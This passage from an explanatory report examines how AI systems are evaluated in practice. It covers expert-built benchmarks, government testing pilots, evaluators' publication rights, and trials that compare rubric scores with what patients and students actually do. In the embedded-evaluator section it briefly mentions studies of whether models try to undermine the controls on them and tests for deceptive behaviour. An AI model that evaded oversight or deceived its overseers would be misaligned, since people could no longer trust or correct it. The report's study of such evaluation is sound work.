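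The report also limits its claim, as other evaluators could. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to risk but can't show whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish. A companion benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. Biosecurity experts chose these pathogens for their potential use as weapons, a choice a developer couldn't make safely or competently alone.

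Experts chose the questions in the virology test, but developers can now run it on their own models and decide which results to publish. A developer could leave out a bad result or report only the text-only subset, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. The report states that restriction plainly, and readers should look for a similar statement before comparing two companies' scores.

### Singapore's paired testing

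Most companies that deploy AI know their own field but have nobody who can build a test. Singapore's government tried to solve this by introducing them to companies that can.

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The participants worked in ten industries, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, and the results came out on 29 May 2025.

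The pairs tested whole applications already in use. The AI Verify Foundation wanted to codify good practice for such tests, because most existing work focused on the safety of the underlying models. An application can fail in more places than the model alone, since a company connects the model to its own data and systems. How much error is tolerable also depends on the use, because a mistake that would only annoy a shop's customer might injure a patient.

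In this arrangement, the deploying organisation provides knowledge of the field and the testing firm provides the methods. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that the pilot's organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. The pharmacist who helps write the questions therefore also needs to be available to interpret the scores, and a testing contract should reserve hours for both tasks.

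Those hours were probably scarce. The foundation counts "hundreds of hours" of work by more than 100 participants. If that means fewer than 1,000 hours, each application received fewer than 60 hours on average, including the testers' time. By comparison, the pharmacy chain's plan includes 200 hours for pharmacists alone.

The deployer's experts also have an interest in the result. They know the most about the application, but they may have helped choose it, and their employer wants to keep using it. A testing firm that hopes for repeat business may also be reluctant to press an awkward finding. The pharmacy chain could reduce this problem by having an outside pharmacist write some of the cases and read the failures.

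The foundation published 17 case studies, which makes the pilot useful to other companies. The case studies are poor evidence about how safe deployed AI is in general, because organisations with troubled systems were less likely to volunteer. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show that pairing finds more failures than a company would find alone.

Singapore continued the idea with a successor, which the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes. Launched on 7 July 2025 and still running, it connects companies with testers and aims to inform testing standards. The AI Verify Foundation also helped prepare a starter kit of voluntary guidelines. According to the foundation's *What’s next?*, the kit began with four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. These are sensible defaults for a developer, but a chatbot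 that doesn't hallucinate, leak data or give in to attacks could still not mention the ambulance until its last sentence. A company that begins with the kit has to add the risks specific to its own field.

### NIST's common scenarios

The US programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) gives a public agency, NIST, more of the control. In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST wrote the scenarios and the testers' instructions, and the organisations provided access to their systems.

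The scenarios were deliberately harmless. An application that discusses a television series without spoiling the plot stands in for one that must protect private, proprietary or dangerous information. A meal planner stands in for systems that adapt to the user, which carry risks such as harmful bias. A travel guide called Pathfinder stands in for systems that state false information confidently. People can write questions about a series such as *Friends* without a security clearance, and NIST can publish all of the questions.

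But a stand-in gives only indirect evidence. A system that keeps plot twists secret may still reveal a patient's diagnosis, because its developer built the two safeguards separately. NIST can publish its questions, but it has tested only a stand-in. The NNSA's staff tested the real danger, using questions they can't publish.

NIST tested each application with preset prompts, with people trying to break its safeguards, and with ordinary users. The table shows example scores, where 10 is the highest risk. Each column covers a different application with a different task, so NIST warns against comparing columns.

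| Kind of test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, and each kind of test produced the worst result once. If NIST had skipped the preset prompts, the meal planner would have scored 3.39 instead of 6.30. This is a good argument for using several kinds of test, although the higher score is based on little evidence, since NIST's list for the meal planner has only eight preset prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

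For the red-teaming and user sessions, the score is the average of what trained annotators found and what testers reported. Averaging can hide a warning that would count in full if the score were the worst result. If annotators see a serious allergy risk and users notice nothing, the average makes the risk look moderate.

Four annotators made 964 risk judgements, but 334 of these (35%) ended without a verdict on whether the application had broken its rules. Of the rest, 29% were violations. In a set of 267 calibrated judgements, every one had a verdict and 18% were violations. Releasing forbidden content and withholding permitted content both counted as violations, so an application couldn't score well by refusing everything.

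NIST also decided after testing which annotation and questionnaire items counted towards which risk. Deciding this afterwards makes it easier to choose items that suit the data, even unintentionally. NIST says it can do this mapping at the design stage in future, much as the pharmacists should agree on weights before they see results.

NIST's early plans for ARIA gave outsiders a larger role. NIST intended to develop metrics with the participants and to share output from all three kinds of test, so that other researchers could propose their own measures. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run a similar evaluation.

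A pharmacy chain would learn more about its own chatbot from Singapore's approach, because the test would cover its customers' questions. ARIA's approach would be more useful to a regulator who wants to see how several companies' systems handle the same task. But the published example scores label the applications A, B and C, so a customer can't use them to choose a product.

### Practitioners who run their own tests

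An expert who has no partner can use Weval, the free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project. The expert writes a "blueprint", a structured text file that lists the questions and states what a good answer to each should and should not contain. Weval sends the questions to several models, uses models to grade the answers against these criteria, and displays the results.

The pharmacist from the earlier example could enter the question about taking ibuprofen with "my tablets". One statement would require the AI to ask which tablets the customer takes, and another would penalise a plain "yes". The pharmacist chooses the questions, sees every answer and can publish without an AI company's permission.

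Practitioners have made good use of this freedom without Weval. In 2024, election officials and other experts tested five models and announced that about half of the answers were inaccurate. No company could have asked them to soften this result, because they used interfaces that any customer can use.

Such a project lacks somebody to question the measurement. Suppose the pharmacist writes 15 questions, and one model answers 13 well and another answers 12. A results page would show 87% and 80%, and a journalist might report that the first model is safer, even though the difference is one answer, which could change on the next run. A measurement specialist would ask for more questions or repeat runs, or would advise the pharmacist to publish the failures without ranking the models.

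The questions go to the underlying models, not to the pharmacy's own chatbot. The model graders need checking too, and grading 30 answers by hand would take the pharmacist three hours.

These weaknesses matter most when the pharmacist wants a rate or a comparison. One dangerous answer that others can reproduce is worth publishing even if nobody knows how often it occurs. An afternoon with a statistician is probably enough for a small blueprint, and the pharmacist can ask for that help without giving up the right to publish.

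Independent evaluators can test only what the public can access. An outsider has to accept the company's terms to examine a model before release or to see how the company monitors it.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators used to have almost no right to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did all its early work with GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR later explained this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* and asked people not to call the work an audit.

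In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the assessments. The company can require the team of six to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the virology test, as an evaluator.

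OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The table compares these terms with those for METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November.

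| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What else the evaluator can't publish | No further limit stated | Anything based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
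| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Whether the limits affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Of the terms in the table, only Apollo's, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expressly rule out redacting a finding because it looks bad. That protection is worth having, but a company can usually find some confidential detail in the evidence for a bad result and use it to justify a redaction. An evaluator's right to say that something is missing may be more useful, because readers then know to ask about it.

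In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A second expert would especially want to read the redacted evidence, because METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

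### When the findings are unwelcome

Suppose a psychiatrist joins an outside team and finds that an unreleased model encourages people in a manic episode. Under terms like Transluce's, the psychiatrist couldn't publish that result. The full finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management. If OpenAI released the model anyway, the team could test the released version and publish the results, but by then customers would already be using it.

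Suppose an employee then mentions that colleagues had noticed the problem months ago. Under Apollo's terms, the psychiatrist could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence proved it. Such a rule is useful because a casual remark may be wrong, but it is hard to prove what a company knew, and when, without the company's help. The psychiatrist could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

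Under the terms METR worked with, the psychiatrist could probably publish the conclusion but might have to leave out the transcripts behind it. Other psychiatrists would then have to accept or reject the conclusion without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, especially while the methods for measuring these risks are unsettled. Experts found many of the errors in answer keys only when they could see the questions and the reasoning, which supports her argument.

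Companies argue that publishing some information would help malicious actors or competitors. This is convincing for information about nuclear weapons or how to train a stronger model. It is much less convincing for a transcript in which a chatbot gives bad psychiatric advice, since publishing it would not help malicious actors and would help competitors only a little. An expert in medicine, law or education can therefore reasonably ask for broader publication rights than a virologist can.

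A company can also influence evaluators without redacting anything. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be tactful. Access also shapes the findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

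Funding raises the same concern. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company that also evaluates Anthropic's models, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake may find it hard to report findings that would end the relationship.

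A single pharmacist or teacher has less bargaining power than any of these organisations, and many contractors on expert platforms work under strict non-disclosure agreements. For an outside pharmacist who tests the chain's chatbot, a fair contract could be short:

- The pharmacist may publish the conclusions, good or bad, once the chain has had 30 days to read them.
- The chain may remove customers' details and trade secrets, but it gives a reason each time, and the pharmacist may say what kind of evidence is missing.
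- The complete report goes to somebody who can stop the launch, such as the chain's most senior pharmacist.
- The fee is the same whatever the report concludes.

The time limit matters because without one, the company could block a report by delaying it indefinitely. The pharmacist should also get the contract signed before running the first test, while neither side knows whose interests the results will hurt.

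## Checking the evaluation against what happens in use

The pharmacists and the model grader score the text of the chatbot's answer, but a customer's safety also depends on what the customer does after reading it. Suppose the chatbot tells the customer on a blood thinner that black stools can mean internal bleeding and that they should get emergency help now. That earns 12 of the 15 points in the pharmacists' rubric. If the answer also mentions harmless causes, such as iron tablets, the customer may decide that one of those is the explanation and go to bed. Pharmacists and developers could agree on every score and still not know how often this happens. HealthBench has the same limitation, because no patient acts on the replies it scores.

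### Models alone and people using them

The randomised trial that Gringras cites, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured this gap. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

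The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
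|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average. About 26 of the roughly 60 percentage points between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% were therefore lost before the model named the condition, and 34 were lost between the model's answer and the participant's. People often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information. Some of the first loss may also have occurred because the researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while participants often asked something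 else.

Anyone grading the chatbot's text would miss the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human participants. In the first, models answered 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and sometimes scored above 80% on conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. In the second, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing a course of action, so a developer could not have relied on them to find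 the scenarios that confuse real people.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might panic or read more carefully. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the study is easy to repeat with newer models.

Professionals can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

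Penda Health, which runs a network of medical centres in Nairobi, found that how a tool fits into a consultation matters too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of its AI Consult tool in real clinics, describes two earlier attempts. The first used decision trees to show reminders for common conditions, but couldn't cover the variety of patients clinicians saw each day. The second used a language model, and Penda saw some improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback. But the tool still had to give advice at key decisions without producing so many alerts that clinicians stopped reading them, and Penda had to work with clinicians to increase its use. A rubric would give feedback the same score whether a clinician acted on it or closed it unread, so an evaluation should also record how often clinicians open the tool's advice and change their plan.

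### What 28 cases can support

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that good scores often fail to bring real benefits. They list 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and describe three recurring failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from their list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | A convenient measure replaces the thing that matters | About 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot completed had a known type of security flaw, regardless of how much of it passed tests |
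| Temporal collapse | People mistake short-term or assisted results for lasting ones | The therapy chatbot Woebot reduced symptoms over two to three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found weak evidence of longer benefits |
| Distributional concealment | An average hides failures in some groups | An algorithm used healthcare costs to estimate need, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score |

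These are useful names for things to look for, but the cases support them unevenly. The healthcare algorithm is a strong example, because researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses. The Copilot case compares one test of the code with another, and doesn't measure what happened to anyone who used the code. The evidence for temporal collapse is the weakest, because in several of those cases nobody had measured the later outcome. That is a good reason to measure it, but it doesn't show that the outcome was bad.

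At least a dozen of the 28 cases don't involve generative AI. They include hospital alarms and an algorithm used in criminal sentencing. Two aren't deployments. One is an inference from memory research that AI summaries would harm learning, and the other is a general concern that clinicians trust automated advice too much. According to the main text, a model that predicts sepsis missed 67% of cases, but the table describes its performance in outside validation as "high or reasonable". The paper also gives the number of cases as 24, 25 and 28 in different places.

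Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose the cases. A list of failures can't show how often high-scoring systems fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked. Trials are better evidence, and researchers have now run several in education.

### Teaching quality and what students learn

Google has evaluated its AI tutoring work with both ratings and a trial. Google Cloud describes an evaluation of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, that covered accuracy and teaching qualities such as guidance and correcting mistakes. The raters significantly preferred LearnLM.

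In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI report a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. The AEA RCT Registry lists 24 classrooms in each group. In one group, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils' results improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than those in the other classrooms, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. This estimate includes the 31% of pupils who never used the feature. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) reports that stronger students gained most, which the average doesn't show.

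*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but chance is a more plausible explanation for that result (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Students with access also participated much less on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations. If some instructors graded participation, part of the drop in grades may not reflect lost learning.

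*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) avoids that problem by relying mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. About 7,200 students took part, and AI tools designed by their own instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

Who controls the tool may explain part of the difference. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone, and instructors designed the tools at the 19 universities. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describe two other successful trials, and in one of them a human tutor reviewed LearnLM's replies to students. But the trials also differ in age group, subject and type of test. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that one researcher worked on both the university trial and another with tentative signs of benefit for struggling middle-school pupils.

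### Whether any rubric predicted learning

Google's ratings and its trial gave consistent results, but the result for one system can't show that a rubric predicts learning. Showing that would require testing several tutors with different rubric scores, each teaching comparable students.

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, come closest to this. They tested 2,383 people before and after an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each participant had one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor, or no tutoring. Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared the models' lesson plans in pairs, using eight criteria such as whether the plan chose relevant concepts and whether its example answers were correct. The experts' preferences clearly separated most of the models, but the differences in students' gains between the 12 AI tutors used in both halves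 of the study were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.755).

The researchers also scored tutoring conversations using six rules drawn from research on learning, such as whether the tutor asked the student to explain their reasoning. The table compares these scores with the gains for some of the tutors.

| Tutor | Conversation score out of 100 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89 | 12.6 |
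| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66 | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61 | 14.9 |

Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between a tutor's score and its students' gains is about zero. Human tutors scored lowest, but their students gained more than those of all but three AI tutors. The human tutors' low score is partly unfair because they taught by voice and the AI tutors taught by text.

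The rules may still be useful. Each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the 12 averages have a standard deviation of only 1.3, so most of the spread could be noise. With gains this noisy, even a perfect rubric would probably have shown a correlation of only about 0.4, and 12 tutors are too few to detect that. The scores are also crude, because most of the rules require a tutor to do something only once or twice in an hour, and nearly every AI session passed two of the six.

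Students did dispute fewer answers from tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77 across 11 tutors). The experts could therefore recognise good problems, but the study doesn't show that better problems led to more learning within the hour.

Telling the models to teach well had no clear effect either. In a pilot, average gains were 14.3 points with brief instructions and 8.9 with detailed ones, which included advice such as letting students try a problem before giving hints. The detailed instructions did better in two later comparisons, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

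None of this evidence establishes that scores on a teaching rubric predict learning, so it makes sense for a team that writes rubrics to test its own.

### Testing the pharmacy's rubric

The pharmacy chain can start with its urgent-care score. Two models gave different kinds of faulty answers to 200 emergency messages, and the choice between them depended on how customers react to each kind. The chain can check predictive validity by finding out how customers do react.

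Before anyone sees results, the pharmacists and the manager who decides on the launch write down what should happen, to whom, by when and compared with what. The outcome might be the share of customers describing an emergency who contact emergency services or reach a hospital within two hours, compared with the same share among customers whose messages a pharmacist answers.

The comparison matters because people's results also change without the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as a person's capability after using a system minus their capability before, but they also allow comparison with what the person can do unaided at the same time. In the GRE study, people who reviewed their first test and then watched unrelated videos still gained 7.8 points. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the AI tutors' effect would have looked more than twice its real size of about six points.

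Real emergencies are rare, so the team needs an early sign that is cheap to measure. The team could ask people to read a message and the chatbot's answer as if they were the customer, then say what they would do next. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, before staff and platform costs.

Data on usage and satisfaction are easier to collect but can mislead. The instructor-designed tools raised exam scores without changing students' engagement or satisfaction. Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI help improved students' assisted work but made them do worse later without it. A measure that predicts which students gain more also may not show which tutors are more effective. In the GRE study's mathematics sessions, students who solved more practice problems gained more, but tutors whose students sent more messages had only slightly larger gains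 (a rank correlation of 0.20, which could easily be chance).

To test the link, the developers write four versions of the answer to each emergency message, one clear and three with a different type of fault each. They randomly assign 300 people to see each version. This prevents a misleading comparison in which the worst answers all come from the messages hardest to recognise as emergencies. The results below are invented.

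| Answer | Would get help now | Loss compared with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | |
| Buried after the third sentence | 80% | 5 points |
| Conditional | 65% | 20 points |
| Missing | 30% | 55 points |

In Model A's answers, the instruction was missing 6 times, conditional 31 times and buried 13 times. These faults would lead about 10 more people to wait than if every answer had been clear (6 × 0.55 + 31 × 0.20 + 13 × 0.05). In Model B's answers, it was missing 20 times, conditional 7 times and buried 3 times, which would lead about 13 more people to wait. Before rounding, the difference is 2.4 people, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Model A is safer on these messages, although it gave 50 faulty answers and Model B gave 30.

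What people say they would do is still only an indication of what they will do. To check what customers actually do, the chain can introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen branches first and ask customers who agree to a follow-up what they did. A pharmacist has to read the emergency conversations as they arrive and phone anyone who got a bad answer, because the chain can't let customers be harmed to collect data. These calls will change the outcome, so the follow-up should ask what the customer had decided to do before the call.

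With these results, the pharmacists would revise the rubric to cut the penalty for buried advice and make the penalty for a missing instruction nearly three times that for a conditional one. They may also find new criteria in people's explanations. If readers of a clear answer still chose to wait because it listed several harmless causes, the rubric could reward answers that put one next step before any list. The team then tests the revised rubric on new messages.

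### Who has to do it, and why few teams do

| Step | Who has to do it | Why teams skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome | Practitioners, with whoever decides on the launch | It sets a standard that the product can publicly fail |
| Choose an early sign | Practitioners suggest signs; developers check that they can record them | Usage and satisfaction figures are already available |
| Test the link | Developers or a statistician, with whoever holds records of outcomes | It needs consent, shared data and many participants |
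| Revise the rubric | Practitioners decide; developers score older models again | Old and new scores are no longer comparable |

The third step is the hardest because no group can do it alone. The chatbot's developer has the conversations and a hospital has the admission records, but they may not be free to share this data. Detecting small differences also takes many participants. To have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference between two tutors, the GRE study would have needed roughly 900 students for each, and it had about 160. At the study's rate of $50 per participant, that one comparison would cost $90,000.

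Slow outcomes are also an obstacle, because a model may be out of date before the results arrive. Northcutt and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring only what students knew straight after the session. The reason is fair for ranking models but weaker for testing a rubric, which a team may use for years. If a follow-up with students three months later shows that a criterion predicts learning, the team can still use that finding after replacing the AI tutor.

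Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the objection about cost by comparing the cost of better evaluation with the cost of the harms it would prevent. They also propose using cheap measures and simulated users after checking each against real outcomes, but accept that simulated users alone can't certify a system. The failure of simulated patients in the Oxford-led trial supports that caution. A small team can learn more by showing its system's answers to a few hundred real people.

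Some criteria don't need this kind of test. There is already evidence about what happens when patients suddenly stop taking certain drugs, so a pharmacist doesn't need a new study to penalise answers that recommend it. The chain should spend its money on testing criteria whose effect depends on the reader, such as how long an answer is or how many possible causes it lists.
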